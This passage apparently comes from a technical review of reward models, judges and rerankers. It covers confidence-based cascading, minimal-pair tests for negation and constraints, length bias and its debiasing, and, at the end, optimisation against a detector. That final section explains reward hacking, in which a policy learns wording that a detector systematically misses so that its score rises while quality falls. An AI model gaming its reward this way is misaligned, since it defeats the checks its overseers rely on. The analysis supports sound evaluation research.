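Passing a scorer's uncertain cases to another model works only if the scorer tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Jev meets this condition fairly well. Li and colleagues pooled three benchmarks and found that Jev was right on 55% of cases where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 98% where it was 1. They then fixed a confidence cut-off in advance and tested it on 1,610 new pairs, sending the pairs that fell below it to GPT-6. GPT-6 received 31% of the pairs, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

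Subramanian ran a similar test on LLMBar, whose pairs of responses test instruction-following. The decision model pplx-decider sent 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5, and the two models together matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. When the weaker Kev-4B judged the cases first, 80% had to go to Opus for the combination to come within one percentage point of that accuracy.

The cut-offs didn't always carry over to new examples. On RewardBench 2, Subramanian chose them using 78 examples that turned out to be easier than the rest. With those cut-offs, Kev-4B handed off only 16% of cases and finished 17 points below Opus, and Jev handed off none. Subramanian recommends choosing cut-offs on a few hundred labelled examples from the intended use. Li and colleagues found that about 100 can be enough if the developer allows for sampling error by picking a cut-off that looks safe even under a pessimistic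 estimate from the sample. With this method, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5%.

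## Which models notice a negation, a changed number or one broken constraint?

When the right verdict depends on one small detail, large generative models that reason before answering do best, but at least one small encoder comes close. Training on pairs that differ only in such a detail seems to matter more than the direction a model reads in. Some reward models use the instruction so little that they could hardly detect a violation of it. Most of the tests below use searches or mathematics problems rather than instructions with constraints.

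### How a minimal-pair test works

Two inputs form a minimal pair if they differ in one detail and that detail reverses the right verdict. One example is the summary with the price and the same summary without it. They have the same topic and tone, so a model can't use those to pick the right one. In a pair that tests numbers, the company would enter two new markets in one summary, as in the report, and three in the other.

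A correct choice on one pair can still be an accident. A model with a general dislike of prices would prefer the price-free summary whatever the instruction was. To rule this out, a tester adds a second instruction under which the other summary should win. Suppose a reward model gives these (invented) scores:

| Instruction | Summary with the price | Summary without it | Should win |
|---|---|---|---|
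| "… without mentioning prices" | 0.7 | 1.2 | Without |
| "… and mention the new price" | 0.8 | 1.1 | With |

The model prefers the price-free summary both times, so it is right about the first instruction and wrong about the second.

*When Direction Matters* (2026), a study of search models under reversed instructions, splits such results into a fixed preference and a response to the instruction. Let $d_1$ be the lead of the price-free summary under the ban on prices, and $d_2$ its lead under the request for one. Then

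$$p = \frac{d_1+d_2}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

where $p$ is the fixed preference and $t$ is how far the instruction moves the model. In the example the leads are 0.5 and 0.3, so $p$ is 0.4 and $t$ is only 0.1. The model gets both instructions right only if $t > |p|$.

A model that ignores the instruction has $t = 0$, so it always fails at least one of the two. It can't detect violations, because the same text breaks one instruction and obeys the other. It could still do well on an ordinary benchmark if the compliant responses there are also better written.

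Testers usually give credit only if both verdicts are right. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always prefers the same text scores 0%.

### Shared words and factual claims

Natural language inference (NLI) models can score well by relying on word overlap. HANS, a test set from 2019, includes pairs such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it. BERT trained on MNLI labelled most such pairs as entailment. In MNLI, a premise usually does entail a hypothesis that contains only its words, so the shortcut barely lowers a model's score on the ordinary test. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data removed most of the errors, and later encoders with better pretraining made fewer errors even without those pairs.

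Ettin's encoders score higher than its decoders on MNLI, but that lead calls for caution because part of any MNLI score may come from words the two sentences share. A detector that relied on shared words would accept "the company delayed its suppliers" when the instruction asked for a sentence saying that suppliers delayed the company.

Fact-checking models apply NLI to generated text, with a source document as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained small models to check every fact in a claim, using examples that GPT-4 wrote with realistic factual errors. A model could find some of these errors only by combining several sentences of the document. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at 1/400 of the cost. It is built on Flan-T5, which reads the text with a bidirectional encoder and answers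 with a decoder.

The result shows that training on well-chosen errors can improve a small model substantially. It doesn't show that a small checker can match today's judges, because GPT-4 is now an old model. In the worked example, such a checker could catch a summary that changes the number of new markets, because the report gives a different number. It wouldn't help with the word limit, which doesn't depend on the report's content.

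### Negation in search

*NevIR* (2023) tests search models on minimal pairs, here two passages that differ only in a negation, such as a box that is "locked" in one and "unlocked" in the other. Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each passage. A model passes if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Most search models of the time did worse than guessing, which means they tended to rank the same passage first for both queries.

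van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, added rerankers that reason in writing before answering "true" or "false". The table combines their results. People get 100%.

| Model | Design | Parameters | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on NLI | Encoder | 184M | 30.2% |
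| BGE base | Encoder | 270M | 32.2% |
| Jina v2 | Encoder | 278M | 65.2% |
| BGE v2-m3 | Encoder | 568M | 43.5% |
| MonoT5-base | Encoder with a decoder | 223M | 34.9% |
| MonoT5-3B | Encoder with a decoder | 2.85B | 50.6% |
| RankLLaMA | Decoder-based scorer | 7B | 31.6% |
| RankLLaMA | Decoder-based scorer | 13B | 43.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Generative | 7B | 46.3% |
| Rank1 | Generative, with reasoning | 7B | 65.1% |
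| Rank1 | Generative, with reasoning | 32B | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | – | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Generative, with reasoning | – | 77.3% |

Mistral, GPT-4o and o3-mini had an advantage because they processed both passages together and generated a ranking, while the other models scored each passage separately.

The encoders alone range from 30% to 65%. Jina's reranker is about the same size as BGE base but scores twice as high. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that it learned from more or better examples of negation. It may have learned from NevIR's own training pairs, which had been available for about a year when the reranker came out, but its training data isn't public.

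Reasoning seems to help a lot with negation. The 7-billion-parameter Rank1, which reasons before it scores a document, did more than twice as well as RankLLaMA on the negation test NevIR, although both learned from the web searches in MS MARCO. But Rank1 starts from a newer model, Qwen 2.5 rather than Llama 2, and Weller and colleagues used NevIR scores to decide when to stop training it. They didn't include the right comparison, which would be a reranker trained from Qwen 2.5 on the same examples to score documents without reasoning first.

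This is consistent with the last section, where reasoning made rerankers worse at ordinary search by blurring the differences between partly relevant passages. NevIR has no partly relevant passages, since one of the two passages meets the condition and the other contradicts it.

#### When a judge gives both texts full marks

*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the BGE v2-m3 encoder with Qwen3-14B, which reasoned before grading each passage from 0 to 4. When the models scored only the two passages in a pair, BGE got both queries right in 43.4% of pairs and Qwen in 48.2%. But BGE got more individual queries right, 70.0% to Qwen's 64.8%. Most of Qwen's errors were ties, as it gave both passages the same grade for 777 of 2,736 queries.

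In a second test, the models reranked 20 passages per query, and an ordinary search score broke ties. When Qwen graded the two passages differently, it ranked the right one first 91.9% of the time. In most ties, it gave both passages a 4, the grade for explicitly satisfying every condition. A detector that did this would miss the violation, and its grade would give no indication of uncertainty.

Some of those ties may be justified, since people who reviewed 76 of the development queries couldn't choose between the two passages in 19 cases. Bian and colleagues note that they compared whole procedures, with different prompts and ways of scoring, so the results don't isolate the models. BGE also ran much faster, taking about six minutes on one graphics processor, while Qwen took about six and a half hours for the second test alone, though the two workloads weren't identical.

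### Following written search instructions

A NevIR query has one condition, but search instructions can have several, which makes them closer to the instructions people give a chatbot. *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses 104 queries with the detailed instructions that professional assessors had used to judge relevance. Annotators added conditions to each instruction that disqualified about half of the relevant documents. A reranker that follows the new instruction should rank those documents lower than before.

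Their measure, p-MRR, compares a document's rank under the original instruction, $R_{\text{og}}$, with its rank under the new one, $R_{\text{new}}$:

$$\text{p-MRR} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{og}}} - 1 & \text{if the document moved up} \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{og}}}{R_{\text{new}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A disqualified document that drops from second place to eighth scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and one that climbs from eighth to second scores −0.75. A model that ignores the instruction leaves every document in place and scores 0. Papers report the average multiplied by 100.

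The encoder MonoBERT scored −3.5, the larger MonoT5-3B scored 2.5, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 10.1. FollowIR-7B, which Weller and colleagues trained on instructions of this kind, scored 12.2. They found that the weaker models treated the instruction as a list of keywords. This would explain the negative scores, because an instruction to exclude documents about construction costs adds the words "construction" and "costs" to the search.

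Newer rerankers show a similar split. Zhang and colleagues tested their Qwen3 rerankers, which are decoder-based, against three encoders. The encoders scored between −1.6 and 0.0, while the Qwen3 models scored 5.4 with 0.6 billion parameters, 14.8 with 4 billion and 8.1 with 8 billion. The Jina reranker, an encoder that did very well on NevIR, scored −0.7 here, so noticing a negation in a passage is evidently a different skill from obeying a paragraph of conditions.

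The Qwen3 rerankers take an instruction as a separate part of their input, and they start from language models that can already follow instructions. An encoder without such training may fail for that reason rather than because of its architecture, so these results don't establish that decoders are better. The developers also ran this test themselves.

Generative rerankers do fairly well too. *mFollowIR* (2025) extends the test to Persian, Chinese and Russian. On this version, Rank1 scored 4.4 with 7 billion parameters, 3.6 with 14 billion and 10.1 with 32 billion, while RankLLaMA scored within 0.2 of zero. Rank1 had no training on search instructions, so its ability probably comes from its base model or its written reasoning.

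p-MRR has a weakness, though, because it rewards movement in one direction only. In *When Direction Matters*, the search model Promptriever had the best FollowIR score of those compared, yet it never passed a stricter test in which the instruction was reversed and every verdict had to reverse with it. Two other models with FollowIR scores near zero did better on that test. A developer who relied on FollowIR alone would have picked the wrong model for detecting reversals.

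#### One question per clause

*Beyond Content Relevance* (2024) introduced InfoSearch, a search benchmark whose instructions are closer still to ordinary constraints. They concern a document's audience, keywords, format, language, length or source. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) used InfoSearch to test a checklist approach that splits each instruction into clauses, has a small judge model answer one question per clause, and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

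Multiplying the probabilities that a response meets each constraint lowers the score for a single failure much more than averaging them does. If the probabilities for three constraints are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 but the product is 0.08.

With the same judge, splitting the instruction into single clauses raised a measure of sensitivity to instructions from 32.9 to 47.6. The full method scored 50.9, compared with 33.5 for GPT-4o when it ordered the documents itself. However, GPT-4o scored higher on a stricter measure of compliance, 32.1 to 19.2, and splitting the instruction lowered the judge's raw scores. Asking about one clause at a time evidently makes a small judge react more to instructions, but not always correctly.

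Ready-made cross-encoders also struggle when a qualifier, such as a date, determines the answer to a question. In *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026), the better of two such encoders was 35 to 51 points less accurate on hard questions than a method built on the generative model Llama 4 Scout. The encoders weren't trained for the task and scored each passage separately, so the difference in architecture doesn't fully explain the gap.

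### Do reward models use the instruction?

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this called Contrast Instructions, which pairs similar instructions that need different answers. One example is "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. A reward model should prefer "Random Access Memory" for the first question and "Read-Only Memory" for the second.

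Reward models trained from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chose the right response for an instruction 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people and 50% for guessing. When choosing the right instruction for a given response, the models scored 49.4% and people 81.7%.

The 49.4% result is less informative than it seems because choosing between instructions requires comparing rewards across prompts, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine how those rewards compare. The 53.6% result is more worrying because it comes from comparing two responses to the same prompt, which is what reward models learn to do. The four-score test at the start of this section also avoids comparing rewards across prompts, since each lead is between responses to one instruction.

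These models date from 2023, and newer reward models do use the prompt. The clearest evidence comes from *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), despite its title. The researchers had reward models pick the best of several solutions to mathematics problems, then hid the problem from the models or replaced it with a different one. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

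| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Problem hidden | Problems swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B (outcome), best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B (process), best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

All four are built on decoders. The outcome model scores the whole solution, and the others are process reward models.

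Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself, because hiding the problem had little effect. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hiding the problem removed only 0.4 points, but that was about a fifth of the 2.1 points the reward model had added. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points.

Swapping the problems did far more damage. It removed nearly all the benefit of the larger Skywork model and made selection with either Llama model slightly worse than no selection. Swapping would not have affected a model that scored solutions without using the problem. Changing the numbers in a problem also moved the rewards a lot, and on school mathematics it moved them more than swapping did. So these models detect a changed number, at least when the solution depends on it.

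Hiding the problem from a reward model probably does little harm, because a solution usually repeats enough of the problem for the model to evaluate it. The 47-word summary, however, contains no sign that the user banned prices, so a reward model that never receives the instruction cannot detect that the last sentence violates it.

That makes hiding the instruction a useful check on a benchmark. If a reward model still does better than chance, the compliant responses must differ from the others in some way unrelated to the instruction. HH-RLHF failed a version of this check in Dou and colleagues' experiments. The Precise IF prompts in RewardBench 2 would be good to check next.

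Swapping is the better test of a model. A developer can take pairs that differ in one constraint, reverse that constraint, and count how often the model judges correctly both before and after the change. Random swaps, like those of Xu and colleagues, are easier to make, but a model can notice that a summary doesn't answer a request for a haiku even if it can't apply a ban on prices.

### Subtle errors and harmless changes

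RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, varies the response. It includes pairs of otherwise similar responses in which the worse one has a subtle error. In the RLBFF experiments, the reasoning model did slightly better on RM-Bench than the non-reasoning one, but the two had different base models.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) varied the verifiers' reasoning and size separately. The verifiers had to choose the one fully correct program from two to five written by the same language model. In the hard version, the wrong programs still passed at least 70% of the tests. Reasoning added little for verifiers with 1.5 billion parameters but was essential at 14 billion, and it mattered most when the wrong programs were nearly correct. A small model may not reason well enough to find the flaw, however much it writes.

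Zang and colleagues tested the opposite ability in *Reward Auditor*. They made changes that should *not* affect the verdict, such as adding a random web link to the prompt or replacing words in the responses with synonyms, and measured how far a reward model's confidence in the better response fell. The severity of a drop is the average fall divided by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta M)}$$

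Across 26 reward models, changing the responses did more harm than changing the prompts, and synonyms and translation did the most. Zang and colleagues suspect that the models match words more than meaning. On chat, Qwen3-8B as a generative judge had severities of 0.11 for synonyms and 0.14 for translation, compared with 0.35 and 0.44 for Skywork's scalar model built on Qwen3-8B. But two scalar models with 27 billion parameters had no significant drop under any of the ten changes, so a scalar head doesn't necessarily make a model fragile. Only three of the 26 models were generative, too few to compare the designs.

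A reward model that ignored the prompt completely would be perfectly stable when someone added a web link to the prompt. The stability audit is therefore informative only alongside a minimal-pair test, because a good detector has to ignore the substitution of a synonym but react to the addition of a "not".

### Which explanation fits best?

The direction of attention can't explain most of the differences. On NevIR, encoders of nearly equal size differ by 33 points, and the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA, which is causal, scores within a point of BGE base. Generative models score highest, and as far as anyone knows they are also causal.

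Training pairs explain more than architecture does. The responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways. If a prompt bans prices from a summary, the winning summary may follow the ban but also be better organised and more accurate. A reward model can then separate the pair by organisation and accuracy alone. Once it does, the Bradley-Terry gradient shrinks, leaving little signal to teach the model about the ban. In a minimal pair, the summaries differ only in whether they include prices, so the model has to use that difference to separate them.

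The fine-tuning experiments by van den Elsen and colleagues support this. Training on NevIR's 948 training pairs raised the score of MonoT5-base, a small model with a bidirectional encoder, from 34.9% to 71.3%. That is far above the score of MonoT5-3B, which is 13 times its size but did not have this training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a large causal model, reached about the same level as MonoT5-base after training on the same pairs.

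Such training made MonoT5-base worse at ordinary search, although choosing a checkpoint by both abilities instead of by NevIR alone raised its search score from 0.16 to 0.30 without making it worse at negation. What it learned also carried over to ExcluIR, a set of queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. The three other models in the experiment, including Mistral, showed no such transfer. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute this to MonoT5's size and to its reading the query and document together. Size can't be the reason, since Mistral is about 30 times larger. Bidirectional reading might be, but one model is weak evidence for that.

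The same experiments are relevant to compression, the idea that one vector can't hold every detail of a response. Before the extra training, search models that turn each passage into a single vector mostly did worse on NevIR than ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token. After it, both kinds scored about 50%. Reading the query and passage together, as MonoT5 does, mattered more than the number of vectors. Jina's encoder also reads them together and reaches 65% with a score computed from one vector, so one vector can represent a negation. NevIR's queries don't test whether it can also record which of five constraints a response meets.

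Larger models in the same family can do better, as with MonoT5 and RankLLaMA, but not reliably. On FollowIR, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker beat the 8-billion one. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of reasoning, because the best models on NevIR tend to be both large and able to reason. In Aletheia, which varied size and reasoning independently, reasoning helped only the larger verifiers.

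## Does the length of a response distort the verdict?

Length distorts many verdicts, and the term "length bias" covers three separate problems. A reward model can score answers higher just for being long, miss a small violation in a long text, or receive only the start of a text that exceeds its input limit. The bias toward long answers comes mostly from training data, and some recent reward models instead penalize answers for being long. Architecture most clearly affects how much text fits into the input.

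### Three problems with one name

The first problem is that reward models can learn to favour longer responses. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects evidence on such shortcuts, longer responses are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards any feature that separates winners from losers, so an encoder and a decoder trained on those pairs can both learn this preference. Such a model might prefer the 140-word summary to the corrected short one, although the instruction sets a limit of 100 words.

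The second is dilution. In the worked example, the sentence with the price makes up 17 of the 47 words. In a 2,000-word text it would make up less than 1%. Attention weights add up to one, so the other tokens compete with the price for weight. If one token's match score is higher by $a$ than the scores of $n-1$ equal competitors, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+n-1}$$

If one token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, it gets 72% of the attention weight among 60 tokens but only 7% among 2,000. With a lead of 10, it still gets 92% among 2,000. Encoders and decoders both compute these weights with a softmax, so a long response can dilute attention in either. Both could also learn to give relevant tokens a larger lead if they are trained on long examples.

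Truncation is the third way length can distort the verdict. BERT accepts 512 tokens, which have to hold both the instruction and the response. If the software cuts off the rest, a price in the last paragraph never reaches the model. Ettin's encoders accept 8,192 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000. The limit depends on how a model represents positions and on the lengths of the texts it was trained on. Older encoders typically have a short limit, but reading in both directions doesn't require one.

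Length can legitimately affect the verdict when an instruction sets a word limit or asks for many things, since including them usually takes a longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which a policy was rewarded for meeting written criteria. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses met them more often. There was no such link for criteria that required something to be absent, such as a ban on prices.

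### How to measure a preference for length

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between reward and length, but it can't separate a preference for length from a preference for good answers that happen to be long. Length-matched pairs avoid this problem. In *JudgeBench* (2024), the right and wrong answers in each pair come from the same model and average 562 and 561 tokens. Individual pairs can still differ in length, so some testers also split a benchmark by whether the better answer is the longer one. IF-RewardBench allows this split because the better answer is longer in 49% of its pairs.

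Rewriting responses gives more control. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong and a correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. A language model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer. The last column shows the results after an edit described below.

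| Reward model | Design | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Encoder | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | Decoder | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | Decoder | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| RewardBench 2 team's Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

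The encoder couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at equal length. Its 83.7% score came from length alone, and its performance fell back to chance after the edit. The decoders could tell them apart, but padding made them more likely to choose the wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the decoders' training data to remove a preference for long answers. The encoder is older and was trained on different data, so the contrast isn't evidence about architecture.

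On RewardBench 2, rewards from all four decoders rose with response length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). That correlation alone would have been misleading, because the same models gave padded responses lower rewards when the question and the correctness of the answer stayed fixed.

### Where the preference sits in a reward model

Two recent projects changed trained reward models to see whether that would remove the preference. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured each neuron's activation at the last token. They picked the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with length or one of four other surface features, such as bold text, and fixed those activations at their median values. They fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter scorer, and under 0.1% in the larger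 FsfairX. Most of these neurons were in early layers.

The results on RewardBench pairs, before and after, were:

| Model and change | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, neurons fixed | 89.9% → 90.2% | 89.3% → 89.4% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 95.1% → 95.3% | 77.9% → 78.0% |
| FsfairX, simple length penalty | 95.1% → 93.5% | 77.9% → 85.1% |

FsfairX had a clear bias, with a 17-point gap between the two kinds of pair, and fixing the neurons barely changed it. Subtracting a small amount of reward for every character halved the gap, with a loss of less than two points on the other pairs. The early neurons therefore show where the model registers length, but not necessarily where length affects the reward. Other neurons probably carry the same information.

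Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, left all the layers alone and edited only the weights $w$ of the scalar head. They first estimated a direction $C$ in which the final vector $h$ tends to move as a response gets longer, then reduced $w$ along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the head ignores that direction completely. The method has similar edits for formatting, confidence, flattery and other features, and it picks the edits for each new dataset without knowing which responses are better. With up to four edits combined, the average accuracy of five decoder-based scorers changed as follows:

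| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, style biases | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| Human choices that went against length and formatting | 32.8% | 50.8% |

The last test has 1,000 pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter one, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. For a Skywork scorer with 1.7 billion parameters, the method ranked length as the most important feature on this test, and one edit raised accuracy from 22.9% to 39.3%. A scorer that always chose the shorter response would get 100%, so this test can't show whether an edit makes a scorer favor short responses too much. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues let each edit lower accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by at most two points.

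The edit by Fein and colleagues is closely related. They averaged the final vectors of padded answers and of short ones, took the normalised difference $p$ between the averages, and removed that direction from $h$. With a linear head this amounts to editing the head, because

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

So the final vector still contains information about length, and much of the bias depends on how the head weighs it. The head learns its weights from preference pairs, which again suggests that the training data is a source of the bias. Changing the training objective also helps. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a term based on how well the prompt can be reconstructed from the response, since padding doesn't improve the reconstruction. With this term, a 9-billion-parameter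 Gemma 2 scorer rose from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench with no change to its architecture.

Attempts to remove the influence of length can also overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two earlier remedies: balancing the lengths in the training data and giving length a separate head. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

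### Do generative judges prefer longer answers?

Length distorts the verdicts of many generative judges, though the strongest are about as resistant as the best scalar models. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this for a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of responses that people had ranked and had a language model shorten the better response and lengthen the worse one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

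| Judge | Type | Correct on original pairs | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | Generative | 84.9% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 86.9% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | Generative | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | Generative, trained to judge | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 85.2% | 12.5% |
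| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| RewardBench 2 team's Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.5% | 38.2% |

Qwen3-8B lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts as a prompted judge, while the Skywork scorer built on it lost 12.5%. That scorer also had much more training on preferences, so its scalar output may not explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects generative judges from bias in general. The pattern is weaker for length, since Kimi-K2, which doesn't reason extensively before judging, was less affected than o4-mini.

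The last model in the table also appears in the mathematics test above, where it penalised padding more than any other model did. In this test, it often chose the wrong response when that response was longer. A model can evidently penalise length in one kind of text and favour it in another, so a developer should measure length bias on the kind of responses the detector will judge.

These percentages may overstate the bias, because shortening a response can remove something useful. A second language model checked the rewritten pairs and kept 291 of 500, the lowest number for any bias in the benchmark. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier.

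No study seems to have tested all three designs on the same length-controlled responses. Fein and colleagues compared an encoder with decoder-based scorers, and Zhou and colleagues compared decoder-based scorers with generative judges. Running generative judges on the padded mathematics answers would fill this gap with little effort, since the data are public. A fair test of encoders, however, would also need an encoder trained on the same preferences as the decoders.

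### Small violations in long inputs

Judges can fail on inputs much shorter than their context limit. *LongRM* (2025) tested preference judgements with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most models performed well on contexts under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all of them scored below 50%, the score for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B accepts about 128,000 tokens, so truncation can't explain its drop at 4,000. At 128,000 tokens it scored 0% on long-form reasoning, which is so far below guessing that it may have stopped giving usable verdicts. Qwen3-8B did nearly as well as models with 70 billion parameters, so size didn't help much.

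A long list of requirements can also make a violation harder to detect. *MultiConIR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested rerankers on pairs of documents that differed in one condition of the query. The BGE v2-m3 encoder ranked the right document higher 87.1% of the time when the query had one condition, but only 44.9% of the time when it had ten. A decoder-based BGE reranker fell from 91.1% to 56.1%, and FollowIR-7B from 83.4% to 43.5%, so accuracy dropped sharply for both designs. Part of the difficulty comes from the test, because the wrong documents seem to share more words with the queries. Keyword search ranked them higher at every query length. Still, the results are another reason to check one constraint at a time.

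There is less evidence on how document length affects each type of model. *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well rerankers find the part of a scientific paper that answers a reviewer's comment, with candidates ranging from short captions to whole sections. The BGE encoder put the right part in its top ten 16.2% of the time, and the best language model, scoring by the probability of "Yes", did so 21% of the time. These totals don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, and the two models also differ greatly in size. Longer documents can hurt generative rerankers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025), a model that ranks a whole list at once did best with 128 tokens per document and noticeably worse with 256. Comparing documents two at a time was more robust when a strong search model had supplied them.

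How a developer reads the score out of a model can matter more than the model. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) used over 4,000 cases in which the longest irrelevant document was at least five times as long as the relevant one. One method that ranks documents by the attention inside Llama 3.1 8B put the relevant document above the irrelevant one in only 31% of cases. Using selected attention heads from the same model and calibrating the scores raised this to 69%.

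### Splitting the text and combining the scores

Splitting a long text into pieces deals with truncation and reduces dilution. Researchers have already done this with NLI models, which are usually trained on premises of one or a few sentences and did poorly when given whole documents as premises to check summaries. SummaC, a method from 2022, instead compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the document. Its simplest version scores each summary sentence by its best support anywhere in the document, then averages those scores. A version that learns how to combine the scores reached 74.4% balanced accuracy across six datasets, about five points above earlier methods.

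The average is a poor choice for detecting violations. Suppose a detector gives the sentence with the price a violation probability of 0.9 and every other sentence 0.05:

| Response | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 40 sentences | 0.07 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, using the highest sentence score detects the violation in both responses, while using the average detects it in neither. But each additional sentence adds another chance of a false alarm, as each additional item on a checklist does. If each harmless sentence has an independent 2% chance of causing a false alarm, a compliant response of 40 sentences has a 55% chance of at least one, so longer texts need a stricter cut-off.

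Newer work on search uses a compromise. *Efficient Long-Document Reranking via Block-Level Embeddings and Top-k Interaction Refinement* (2025) divides each document into short blocks and combines the scores of the best-matching ones. A small network then refines those blocks. The full method raised nDCG on one year of web searches from 0.395 to 0.451 with the same number of blocks. Combining scores makes sense for judging relevance, because several good blocks are useful evidence of it, but a response can break a ban with a single sentence.

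How sentence scores should be combined depends on the constraint. If the instruction bans something, the response should get the score of its worst sentence, but if it requires a mention of something, such as the new distribution centre, the best sentence's score should be used because one mention is enough. A word limit or a consistent tone has to be checked across the whole text. Splitting a response into sentences also hides contradictions between distant sentences, like some of the errors in MiniCheck's training examples. Larger overlapping pieces would catch some of these, and a model with a long context window could check the rest.

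## What happens when a model is optimised against the detector?

When developers train a model on a detector's score, or use the score to select responses, the responses usually improve at first. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers have seen this with scalar reward models, generative judges and even exact code checkers. In recent comparisons, generative judges that reason have often worked better as rewards than scalar models, but the best of those judges were also much stronger models. None of the studies below trained a policy against an encoder and a matching decoder, so we don't know whether reading direction matters here.

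### Why selection favours the detector's errors

Suppose a detector misses 5% of violations, which would look excellent on a test set. A policy then writes 16 summaries that all violate an instruction by mentioning prices. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector catches all 16 is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. At least one summary gets through the other 56% of the time, and a developer who keeps whatever passes will then keep a violation.

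In practice, the detector's misses are rarely independent. If it never recognises "40 euros" as a price, every summary with that wording passes. Such errors make it less likely that one of 16 bad responses passes by chance, but they are worse for training because a policy can learn the wording and use it everywhere.

Usually some of the responses comply, and best-of-n keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 100 breaks the rule but scores higher than any compliant response. The chance of selecting such a response is 1% when choosing at random, 15% with best-of-16, and 63% with best-of-100. The detector is the same in all three cases, and so is its result on a test set of typical responses.

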